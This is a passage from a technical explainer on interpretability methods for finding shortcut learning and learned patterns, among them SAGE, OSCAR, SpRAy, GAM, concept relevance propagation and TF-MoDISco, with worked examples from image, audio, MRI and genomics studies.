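Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on several thousand subsets of features and checking whether a subset's total score predicted the model's performance. SAGE came first on three of five datasets and close to first on the others. A simple permutation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss in accuracy, often did almost as well, for instance 0.992 against SAGE's 0.994 on bank marketing data. SAGE needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than computing SHAP scores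 of the loss for every input and averaging them.

Like the SHAP formulation in the hiring example, SAGE's formal definition can credit a feature that the model ignores. The software avoids this by drawing missing values from the whole dataset without conditioning on the known features, but doing so creates off-distribution inputs.

Attributing the loss is also useful after a model goes into service. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, researchers took a model that predicts how long procedures take and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but it sharply changed the share of the error attributed to one room's feature. Plotting these attributions over time also led them to a temporary fault in a hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

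Some scores of this type don't need true labels. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) studies a version of SAGE that measures how well each set of features reproduces the model's own predictions. In the balanced example, u and s would each score 0.25, because the model relies on them equally. Sarpong and Commey caution against using any global Shapley score to select features without further justification, since the Shapley axioms don't guarantee that the top-scoring features form a good subset.

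### OSCAR: comparing the rankings of three models

These methods score features one by one, which doesn't help much if people can't see the shortcut. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, and a diagnostic model might use whatever reveals it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced OSCAR, which looks for such shortcuts by comparing where three networks find their evidence:

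1. Train the networks. The audited model learns the task from possibly biased data. The baseline model learns the same task from data in which the sensitive attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself from the balanced images.
2. Compute an attribution map from each network for every test image.
3. Divide each map into regions, average the scores within each region, and rank the regions from most to least important. The regions can be grid cells, patches that follow edges in the images, or areas from a brain atlas.
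4. Take each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one profile per network.
5. Remove from the audited model's profile and the attribute model's profile whatever a linear fit to the baseline's profile can predict, then correlate what is left. The result is a partial correlation.
6. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone gives a correlation as strong. Resample the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

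Step 5 is needed because two networks may rank regions alike for trivial reasons, such as the face being in the middle of the picture. If each network's profile has a correlation of 0.5 with the baseline's, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.25 between the two networks' profiles. If their actual correlation is 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.73.

By default, OSCAR uses maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights areas using the activations and gradients of a late convolutional layer and does not use a reference. OSCAR also accepts other attribution methods, and Achara and colleagues got similarly stable results with LRP for their two main networks.

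They deliberately biased the training data. In the set of celebrity faces, only 25 of 5,000 men had blond hair and only 25 of 5,000 women did not. The partial correlations were high on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
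| ADNI, brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

High values alone could mean that the method finds shortcuts even where there are none. Achara and colleagues therefore increased the share of training images that broke the pattern, up to 40%. The partial correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the faces, while accuracy on the worst-served group rose. A simple classifier could still predict gender from the internal activations of the balanced face model almost as well as from those of the biased one. The partial correlation therefore tracks the model's bias more closely than a test of whether the model encodes the attribute does.

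OSCAR also splits the partial correlation into a contribution from each region. In the biased face models, the lower face contributed strongly. When Achara and colleagues weakened such regions inside the ResNet50 face model and strengthened the task-related ones, accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 21% to 75%. Moving the same weights to random places left that accuracy at 21%. On the X-rays, ResNet50 improved only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3 got slightly worse.

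The permutation test probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Grad-CAM maps from the last layer of ResNet50 have only 7 × 7 positions, which the software stretches over the image, so neighbouring regions have similar scores. Shuffling the regions removes this smoothness, so two smooth but unrelated maps can appear to agree more than chance would explain. The drop in correlation after rebalancing is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the test.

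### When the shortcut moves

OSCAR's median can miss a rare mark. A region that ranks first in a fifth of the images and last in the rest has a median rank of last. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, a paper from the same research group, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that combining the rankings assumes a shortcut contributes from the same places in every image, and so can hide one that moves or affects only some images.

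Their method keeps the three networks and the regional ranks but computes the partial correlation within each image. It produces two maps per image. The shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model after controlling for the baseline, and the task map shows where it agrees with the baseline after controlling for the attribute model. The method then groups images with similar pairs of maps.

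A single map for the dataset would hide differences between the groups. The share of men among each group's ten most typical face images ranged from 0% to 90%, and in one group the model got nine of the ten wrong. Achara and colleagues used the groups' error rates on half of the test images to predict which images in the other half the model would misclassify. The 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors.

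They tested the maps by covering an eighth of each image. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, covering the main task regions lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering the main shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups widened by 1.7 points. Most of the background remained visible, so the model could still have used it.

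Changing the network's internal activations worked better. Weakening them in the shortcut regions and strengthening them in the task regions narrowed that gap for a vision transformer on Waterbirds from 41.6 to 31.9 points with group maps, but only to 38.2 with a separate map for each image. Group maps also generally did better than one map for the whole dataset, which is the most direct evidence against OSCAR's assumption.

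The newer method still needs someone to name the suspected attribute and label it in the data. Its maps can also mislead, because a region that both networks rank unusually low counts as much towards agreement as one that both rank unusually high. The method groups images by comparing them cell by cell, so if the same shortcut appears in different corners of two images, they can end up in separate groups.

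## Clustering explanations to find a classifier's different strategies

Averaging attributions across inputs can mislead even when every feature keeps a fixed position, because a model may use different evidence for different inputs. Suppose two networks recognise horses in photographs that all have the photographer's name in one corner. In the first network, the horse and the name each contribute 0.5 to the score of every photograph. In the second, the horse contributes 1 in half of the photographs, and the name contributes 1 in the other half. The horse and the name each have an average attribution of 0.5 in both networks. Cropping out the names would halve the first network's score on every photograph, but it would leave the second network's score unchanged on half of the photographs and reduce it to zero on the rest.

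Grouping similar maps before averaging them distinguishes the two networks, because the first has one group of maps and the second has two. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a deep network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, though the average map highlighted only the middle of the picture. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups the maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

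### SpRAy step by step

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the scores within each cell.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is roughly the logarithm of the number of maps.
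4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
5. Use the matching eigenvectors to assign each map to a group.
6. Inspect the maps and images in each group to find out what they have in common.

Many users also plot the maps as points on a plane with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells.

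### How the eigenvalues count the groups

Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair. Let D be a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For any list v with one number per map,

vᵀLv = Σ over linked pairs (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

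This sum is zero only if linked maps have the same number. If the graph consists of separate groups, each group can have its own number. This gives one independent solution per group, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups.

Six maps are enough to see this:

| Links between the six maps | Eigenvalues | Largest early gap | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | After the second | 2 |
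| Two triangles joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | After the second | 2 |
| Every map linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | After the first | 1 |

In the second row, the extra link connects the two groups, so only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. The second eigenvalue is still small, and the gap between it and the third indicates that there are two groups. The second eigenvector is (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), which is positive for one triangle and negative for the other. With more groups, software applies an ordinary clustering method to several eigenvectors together.

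Real groups overlap, which shrinks the gap between eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn around four centres, two units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues were zero. At 0.4 they were slightly above zero, but the gap after the fourth was still clear. At 0.8 the gap had disappeared, although the points still came from four centres. The lack of a gap therefore doesn't show that a model has only one strategy.

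### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. The horse classifier in their best-known result was a Fisher vector model, not a deep network. It describes small patches of the image, summarises how they differ from typical patches, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The team compared it with a deep network they had fine-tuned on the same classes. On horses, the Fisher vector model had an average precision of 80.5% and the deep network 81.6%, so the test results gave no reason to suspect either model.

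SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's maps for horse images into four groups, based on

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in portrait-format photographs
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- a source tag in landscape-format photographs.

The tag is a line of text naming the website that supplied the picture, and about a fifth of the horse images have one. The classifier uses the same evidence in two of the groups, probably because the tag falls in different cells when the software resizes portrait and landscape images to the same shape, so the number of groups is not a reliable count of strategies. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered either the photographs themselves or the deep network's maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group.

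Inspecting individual maps had already revealed the tag, so SpRAy had recovered a known shortcut. Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on it. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped that model from recognising the horse but hardly changed the deep network's output. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the Fisher vector model classify the picture as a horse.

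The same model recognised boats by the water around and below them, and often treated the boats themselves as evidence against the class. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this behaviour partly to the model's design, which summarises separate regions of the image and so makes it easy to learn where a pattern usually appears.

### The padding that manual inspection missed

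SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by copying the pixels along its edges. Aeroplane photographs often have plain sky at the top and bottom, which the copying extended into smooth blue bands. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and the maps in one small group highlighted these bands. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they previously inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand.

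To test the finding, they made the images square in five other ways: mirroring their edges, cropping them, or padding them with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. For photographs without an aeroplane, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, especially at the top and bottom. The shortcut was only partial, since most of the network's evidence still came from the aeroplanes.

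The test was necessary because the maps were made with LRP's αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1), which Sixt and colleagues found largely insensitive to the class. The highlighted bands alone would therefore have been weak evidence about the aeroplane class, and the change in the output when the padding changed is much stronger.

SpRAy can also group moments in time. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to a network playing Breakout, where the player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball. The maps formed two or three groups that matched phases of the game. One group covered the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, when the network had tunnelled through and was keeping the ball above the wall. Clustering the raw screens instead gave many smaller groups.

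### Scaling up to a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a separability score, which compares the distance between its groups of maps with the spread within each group. They averaged the score over several clusterings with different numbers of groups, then inspected the classes with the highest scores first.

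They tested the score on MNIST digits. For each of the ten digits, they gave a fifth of its training images a distinctive colour and trained a separate network. They then coloured every test image to find out how much each network relied on the colour. The networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 fell below 30% accuracy, and all five had high separability scores. The network for 8 also tended to label coloured digits as 8s, but its score was close to zero, so SpRAy missed that shortcut.

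On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues analysed the classifier VGG-16 and found several suspicious groups:

- Garbage truck: the same watermark in the corner.
- Carton: Chinese characters across the middle, and a second watermark at the bottom right.
- Stole: the heads of mannequins wearing the garment.
- Mountain bike: a grey border with a watermark.
- Laptop: near-copies of one computer-generated laptop, with different patterns on the lid.

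To check the ranking, the researchers inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score separated classes with a visible artefact from those without one well. In the other two sets it did little better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artefacts. The check also depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counted as an artefact.

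An artefact that forms a clear group of explanations doesn't always have much effect on predictions. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 of the classes and then pasted each artefact onto every test image. The cutting pattern from jigsaw puzzle images made accuracy collapse, but the garbage truck watermark lowered it only slightly, although it had received high attributions.

Anders and colleagues also tried to find planted patterns from a network's activations, using an existing outlier-detection method. When they pasted a small grey patch onto a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC for finding those images was barely above 0.5. When they pasted the patch onto images of other classes and relabelled those images as aeroplanes, it was 1.0. The relabelled images were easier to find because they showed other objects, such as frogs, while the patched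 aeroplanes differed from the other aeroplanes only by the patch. This is a reason to cluster attributions instead of activations, though Anders and colleagues did not compare the two on the same images.

### GAM: grouping the rankings

For tabular data, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed Global Attribution Mapping, or GAM. It groups inputs whose features have similar rankings and reports the size of each group:

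1. Take the absolute value of each attribution and divide by the total, so that the scores for each input sum to 1.
2. Rank the features of each input by these scores.
3. Measure the distance between every two rankings, giving more weight to features with large scores.
4. Choose K inputs as centres, called medoids, and assign every other input to the nearest one. Replace each medoid with the most central member of its group, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
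5. Report each medoid's scores as the explanation for its group, along with the group's share of the data.

One of the two distances they offer is

d = Σᵢ (score of i in the first input) × (score of i in the second input) × (difference in rank of i)²

Suppose three features score (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for one loan applicant. The distance to an applicant with (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), whose top two features are swapped, is 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. The distance to an applicant with (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), whose bottom two are swapped, is only 0.06. The distance is 0 whenever the features rank in the same order, even if one prediction depends almost entirely on a single feature and the other on all three. GAM also ignores signs, so it can group an applicant whose income helped their application with one whose income hurt it.

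Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which only feature A predicted the class for some samples and only feature B for the rest. They explained 2,000 samples with LIME. When the two kinds of sample were equally common, GAM returned groups of 953 and 1,047. When A was predictive for 75% of the samples, the group for A contained 72%.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that the sizes of these groups varied greatly with the reference, and that with DeepLIFT the feature scores did too. With Integrated Gradients and a reference where the prediction was neutral, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, far from the true shares in either dataset. One likely reason for the variation is that the two kinds of sample occupied different ranges of both features, so any single reference was far from at least one kind. Anyone reporting that a model uses a certain strategy for 30% of its inputs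 should therefore repeat the clustering with several suitable references.

Users also need to choose the number of groups, K, with care, because GAM always returns as many as they request. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing K by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer inputs are to their own group than to the next one. They asked for three groups when testing GAM on recognising poisonous mushrooms. With DeepLIFT, spore-print colour ranked first for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest, but the three groups shared eight of their top ten features on average, so they may be variations on one strategy.

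*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) doesn't require choosing a distance. It starts with many simple models, each of which imitates the complex model near one input, and picks a few that together imitate it well on as many inputs as possible. As few as five were enough on many problems. The method requires explanations that can predict the output for new inputs, which a list of Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT scores can't do by itself.

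### Grouping by concept instead of position

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it has trouble with shortcuts that change position between images, as does the grouping method of Achara, Manickam and colleagues. Suppose each image has four cells, and a watermark is in the first cell of one image and the last cell of another. Their maps are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which don't overlap. But if one of the network's hidden channels responds to the watermark wherever it appears, that channel contributes 1 in both images, so grouping by channel contributions would put them together.

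Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show how to compute such contributions in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Concept Relevance Propagation extends LRP by following only the relevance that passes through chosen hidden units. It scores how much each concept contributed to the prediction and maps where the concept appears in the image. The most typical member of each group can then serve as a prototype, and a new prediction deserves a closer look if its concept scores don't resemble those of any prototype. Someone still has to work out what each hidden channel responds to, usually by looking at the images that activate it most.

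Anders and colleagues found some evidence that hidden layers can reveal shortcuts that pixel maps miss. They clustered attributions at several depths of VGG-16. The groups for "laptop" and "mountain bike" were most distinct at the input, where the artefacts were simple borders and repeated shapes, but the groups for "swimming trunks" were most distinct in a hidden layer. In that layer, the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and the third contained bare male torsos, which the researchers considered a shortcut. An automatic rule that flagged only the most distinct group would have missed this shortcut.

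### Brain scans and the outline of the brain

Deep networks can recognise Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans, often after software has removed everything outside the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied how this step affects what the networks learn. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans together when they split the data.

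They trained a small network on eight versions of the scans. Half of the versions showed the whole head and half only the brain. Within each half, one version kept the normal greyscale image, and the other three turned every point black or white at a different brightness threshold. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept shapes. They trained up to 30 networks for each version, with these average AUROCs:

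| Image | Whole head | Brain only |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Removing the skull helped, while removing the brain's texture made little difference. The average LRP maps highlighted the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on volume and outline, and call this a shortcut. But brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so their shape is also a real sign of illness.

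Tinauer and colleagues' results on scans from their own hospital support the charge better. The greyscale brain-only networks fell from 82% accuracy to 73%, while the whole-head networks stayed at about 72%, so the advantage of removing the skull almost disappeared. Two of the black-and-white brain-only networks fell from nearly 80% to 58% and 52%. The team found that skull removal had shifted the measured brain volumes between the two sources of data, which may explain the drop.

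SpRAy played a smaller part in this study. The groups of maps matched the division into patients and healthy people only in the whole-head, high-threshold version. In that version, the maps in one group highlighted parts of the skull, where evidence of Alzheimer's disease would be unexpected. The maps came from LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which is also largely insensitive to the class, so the groups may partly reflect similarities between the scans. The comparison of the eight versions doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use the maps.

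### Turning sounds into words

Sounds in a recording have no fixed position either, so Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, describe the important moments in words and group the descriptions. They mask short segments of a clip, measure how the classifier's output changes, and keep only the most important tenth of the clip. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then takes each audio model's descriptions of 30 clips per class and extracts five recurring concepts that distinguish the class from the others. A concept is kept if it is extracted from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

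To create shortcuts, they paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the companion and another on target clips without it. Each dataset had 500 clips per class. The table shows how the classifiers trained with the companion did on test clips with and without it. Recall here is the average of a classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

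| Target, companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concept found for the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

Recall fell significantly for the first four pairs, so those classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four companions but described the wind only vaguely, so a person would have had to listen to the clips.

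Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring ignored extra concepts as long as the expected one was present. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also returned "beep" and "explosion". They trace the beep to music that the masking had cut short and the explosion to an audio model misidentifying applause. An auditor who didn't know the right answer might have investigated both.

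The experiment also changed both the classifier and the clips. If people laugh while others clap, an audio model's explanation may include laughter whether or not the classifier used it. Only the dog and clock pair had the companion present when the classifier had not learned to rely on it, and the method correctly left the clock out. Applying the method to the classifiers trained without companions, using clips that contain the companions, would test this for all five pairs.

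## Finding the sequence patterns a genomics model has learned

Patterns in DNA can appear anywhere in the input. But because DNA is a string of letters, a program can align two pieces by sliding one along the other until they match. Researchers use this alignment to turn attributions for thousands of sequences into a list of patterns that a network has learned.

Each strand of DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four types, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one binds to a short pattern, called its motif. The exact sequence can vary somewhat, so biologists usually describe a motif by how often each letter occurs at each position. DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions and pair A with T and C with G, so GATA on one strand is TATC on the other.

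A network can learn to predict where a transcription factor binds from the DNA sequence alone. The attributions for one sequence highlight a few letters, some of them by chance, but a biologist wants to know which recurring patterns, or motifs, the network uses across the whole genome. An older approach reads motifs from the filters in the network's first layer, which act as small pattern detectors. In *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) point out that several filters often share one pattern, so single filters give partial and repeated motifs. Attribution scores instead combine the effects of all the neurons.

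### TF-MoDISco step by step

1. Score every base in every sequence with DeepLIFT or a similar method.
2. Add up the scores in a short sliding window. Keep the windows whose totals rarely occur in shuffled sequences, or in a noise curve fitted to the low scores.
3. Cut out the window with the largest total, along with a few bases on each side. Discard any window that overlaps this fragment by more than half, and repeat. The fragments are called seqlets.
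4. Find each fragment's 500 nearest neighbours with a quick comparison of the short letter patterns they contain. Then slide each pair past each other, on both strands, and record the best match among the shifts that leave at least 70% overlapping.
5. Group the fragments with an algorithm that looks for densely linked communities and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
6. Align the fragments in each group and average their scores position by position. Trim the ends that few fragments cover, then cluster once more with the new boundaries.
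7. Split groups that contain two different patterns and merge near-duplicates. Dissolve groups of fewer than 30 fragments, and move their members to another group if they fit.

The comparison in step 4 also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate what the absent letters would have scored. Suppose the reference is all zeros, and DeepLIFT's multipliers at one position are 0.1 for A, 0.4 for C, 2 for G and 0 for T. If the sequence has a C there, its actual score is 0.4. G's hypothetical score is 2, which suggests that G would fit the pattern better. With hypothetical scores, two fragments of the same motif can match even where their letters differ. The estimate assumes that the multipliers would stay the same if the letter changed.

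To measure how well two aligned fragments match, the program compares their scores x and y at each position:

similarity = Σ sign(x) × sign(y) × min(|x|, |y|) / Σ max(|x|, |y|)

The result is 1 for identical scores and −1 for opposite ones. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer it to correlation, which a single large score can dominate. For example, (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) has a correlation of 0.98 with a list that keeps only the 4 and has zeros elsewhere, and 0.87 with a list that changes only the 4, to zero. The formula above gives 4/11 and 7/11, so it gives a higher score to the list that agrees in more places.

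### Four fragments

The example below uses four invented fragments and only the actual scores, to keep the arithmetic short. Different letters at the same position never match, and each adds its score to the denominator.

| Fragment | Letters | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C G A T A C T | 0, 2, 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | G A T A G C C | 2, 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | T C G A T A G | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 2, 0 |
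| 4 | C A C G T G A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |

Without any shift, fragments 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0, because none of their high-scoring letters coincide. Moving fragment 2 one place to the right lines up the two copies of GATA and raises the similarity to 10/10 = 1. Moving fragment 3 one place to the left gives it a similarity of 9/10 with fragment 1. Fragment 4 shares at most one scored letter with the others at any shift, so its best similarity is about 0.1.

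The first three fragments form a group, and their average after alignment is G 2, A 2.7, T 3, A 2. Averaging them without alignment would have mixed A, T and G at the third position, just as averaging maps across photographs blurs objects that appear in different places. Fragment 4 would become a motif only if the data contained enough similar fragments.

### BPNet and the motifs of stem cells

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) used TF-MoDISco to study mouse embryonic stem cells. They measured, base by base, where the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 bind in 147,974 regions of 1,000 bases each. They then trained a convolutional network, BPNet, to predict these binding profiles from the DNA sequence.

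DeepLIFT explains a single number, but BPNet predicts a whole profile, so Avsec and colleagues explained a weighted sum of the logits along the profile. They used the predicted probabilities as fixed weights so that positions with strong predicted binding counted most. They chose an all-zero reference because its scores agreed best with the effects of mutating the sequence in the model, although saturation can hide such effects.

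TF-MoDISco returned 51 motifs. Eighteen were unusually long (over 40 bases), and most of these came from repeats, such as the remains of ancient viruses that copied themselves around the genome. The copies share nearly all their letters, so counting letters produces one long motif. The averaged attribution scores highlighted only the short stretches that affected predicted binding. Around the Nanog motif, they also showed bases that increased predicted binding about every 10.5 positions, or roughly one turn of the DNA helix, a pattern absent from the letter frequencies.

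Some of the other 33 motifs were very similar, so Avsec and colleagues picked 11 representatives by hand and found 241,005 occurrences of them. Five models trained on different subsets of the data produced broadly the same motifs. Two of the 11 belong to Zic3 and Esrrb, proteins that the original experiments had not measured, and new binding experiments supported both.

The team also used CRISPR to edit a site that contains a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif. Changing two bases in the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 binding there and strongly reduced Nanog binding nearby. Changing two bases in the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding but had no noticeable effect on Sox2. BPNet had predicted this one-way dependence. The experiment is good evidence about that site, but it didn't test the other occurrences. An earlier dataset, in which other researchers had depleted Oct4 or Sox2, provides broader support.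 The regions that responded contained more of BPNet's top-ranked occurrences than of the top-ranked occurrences from two traditional motif tools.

### Duplicates, misses and the fragment limit

Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, object that this process is slow and depends on noisy scores. Their network, ARGMINN, learns motifs that can be read from its first-layer filters. A training penalty discourages two filters from responding to the same stretch of DNA, so each filter tends to learn one motif.

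They compared ARGMINN with the filters of a standard network, with an earlier interpretable network called ExplaiNN, and with TF-MoDISco. To get attribution scores for TF-MoDISco, they ran DeepSHAP on the standard network, using ten shuffled copies of each sequence as references. The totals below cover six simulated and five real datasets, and count each motif once for every dataset where it is relevant.

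| Method | Simulated data: motifs found, of 11 | Simulated data: patterns matching them | Real data: motifs found, of 18 | All data: patterns matching no relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGMINN | 11 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| ExplaiNN | 11 | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Filters of the standard network | 11 | 18 | 11 | 34 |
| DeepSHAP and TF-MoDISco | 11 | 98 | 7 | 142 |

TF-MoDISco found every relevant motif in the simulated data, but about nine times each. In the real data it missed 11 of 18.

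The comparison partly favors ARGMINN. It had only 8 filters, or 20 for the largest tasks, so it could not have returned a long list of duplicates. TF-MoDISco was explaining a different network, which may never have learned some of the missing motifs. On the real datasets, ARGMINN's readable design made it slightly less accurate than the standard network or left it equally accurate.

Tseng and colleagues also limited TF-MoDISco to 10,000 fragments per dataset. If a motif accounts for 400 of 200,000 fragments, a representative sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 of them, fewer than the 2018 version's minimum of 30. The limit exists because comparing fragments takes a lot of time and memory. Avsec and colleagues had found 145,748 significant fragments but clustered only 50,000 for each protein, even with 250 GB of memory.

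Newer studies set the limit much higher. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* (2026) predicts which genetic variants affect gene regulation. It used DeepLIFT and 400,000 fragments, half with positive scores and half with negative. *Integrating multi-omic QTLs and predictive models reveals regulatory architectures* (2026), a study of immune cells, allowed a million fragments and kept only patterns with at least 40 to 50 fragments.

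Evidence from another network suggests that the misses are not inherent to TF-MoDISco. In the ARGMINN comparison, TF-MoDISco missed the HNF motifs in liver-derived HepG2 cells, but *ChromBPNet* (2025) recovered the HNF4 motif in the same type of cell, using a network that predicts accessibility, or how open each stretch of DNA is to proteins. Duplicates remained a problem. Scores for the shape of the accessibility profile gave 49 to 114 motifs per cell line and type of experiment, and a further round of clustering, which also included scores for the total signal, left 41 to 60 per cell line.

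### Inserting a motif to measure its effect

A motif from TF-MoDISco shows which letters tend to score highly together. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, note that it doesn't show how much the motif changes the output. They propose global importance analysis, which inserts the motif into many background sequences and averages the change in the model's output:

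importance = (1/N) × Σₙ [f(xₙ with the motif) − f(xₙ)]

Suppose a model gives three background sequences scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and inserting a motif raises them to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The changes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so the motif's importance is their average, 0.4. Inserting a scrambled version of the motif into the same backgrounds is a useful control because it shows how much of the change comes merely from replacing letters.

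In *Global importance analysis* (2021), Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues used 1,000 backgrounds for each test. They generated some from the average letter frequencies at each position, made others by shuffling real sequences, and took the rest directly from the data. Shuffling removes existing motifs, but also any wider structure that a motif may need. Real sequences keep that structure but may contain other motifs that affect the result.

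The protein VTS1 shows why the background matters. It binds the RNA pattern GCUGG when the pattern lies in the loop of a folded hairpin. Koo and Ploenzke describe a network that had learned this from sequences alone. To test the network, researchers had to build backgrounds that fold into hairpins and place the pattern in the loop, because random backgrounds would not have reproduced this structure.

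Each pair of sequences differs only by the inserted motif, so the average change in the model's output is a causal effect of the insertion. Koo and Ploenzke stress that laboratory experiments are needed to determine whether the motif has the same effect in a cell.

*TSPTFBS 2.0*, a tool for predicting binding sites in plants, applied the test to TF-MoDISco's results. It inserted the best match to each motif at five positions in 1,000 sequences without binding sites and averaged the changes in predicted binding. For one motif, GCACGTGC, it also tried every single-letter change to see which letters mattered.

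The same approach can test pairs of motifs. Avsec and colleagues inserted one motif into random sequences, added a second at different distances, and recorded how predicted binding at the first changed. A nearby Sox2 motif increased predicted Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding, which agrees with the CRISPR results.

### Current models

*JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a standard public database of motifs, now includes a collection of motifs found by attribution. The collection was built by training a separate BPNet model on each human binding dataset, then applying DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. It contains 353 patterns for 240 transcription factors, and its curators required support from binding experiments outside living cells.

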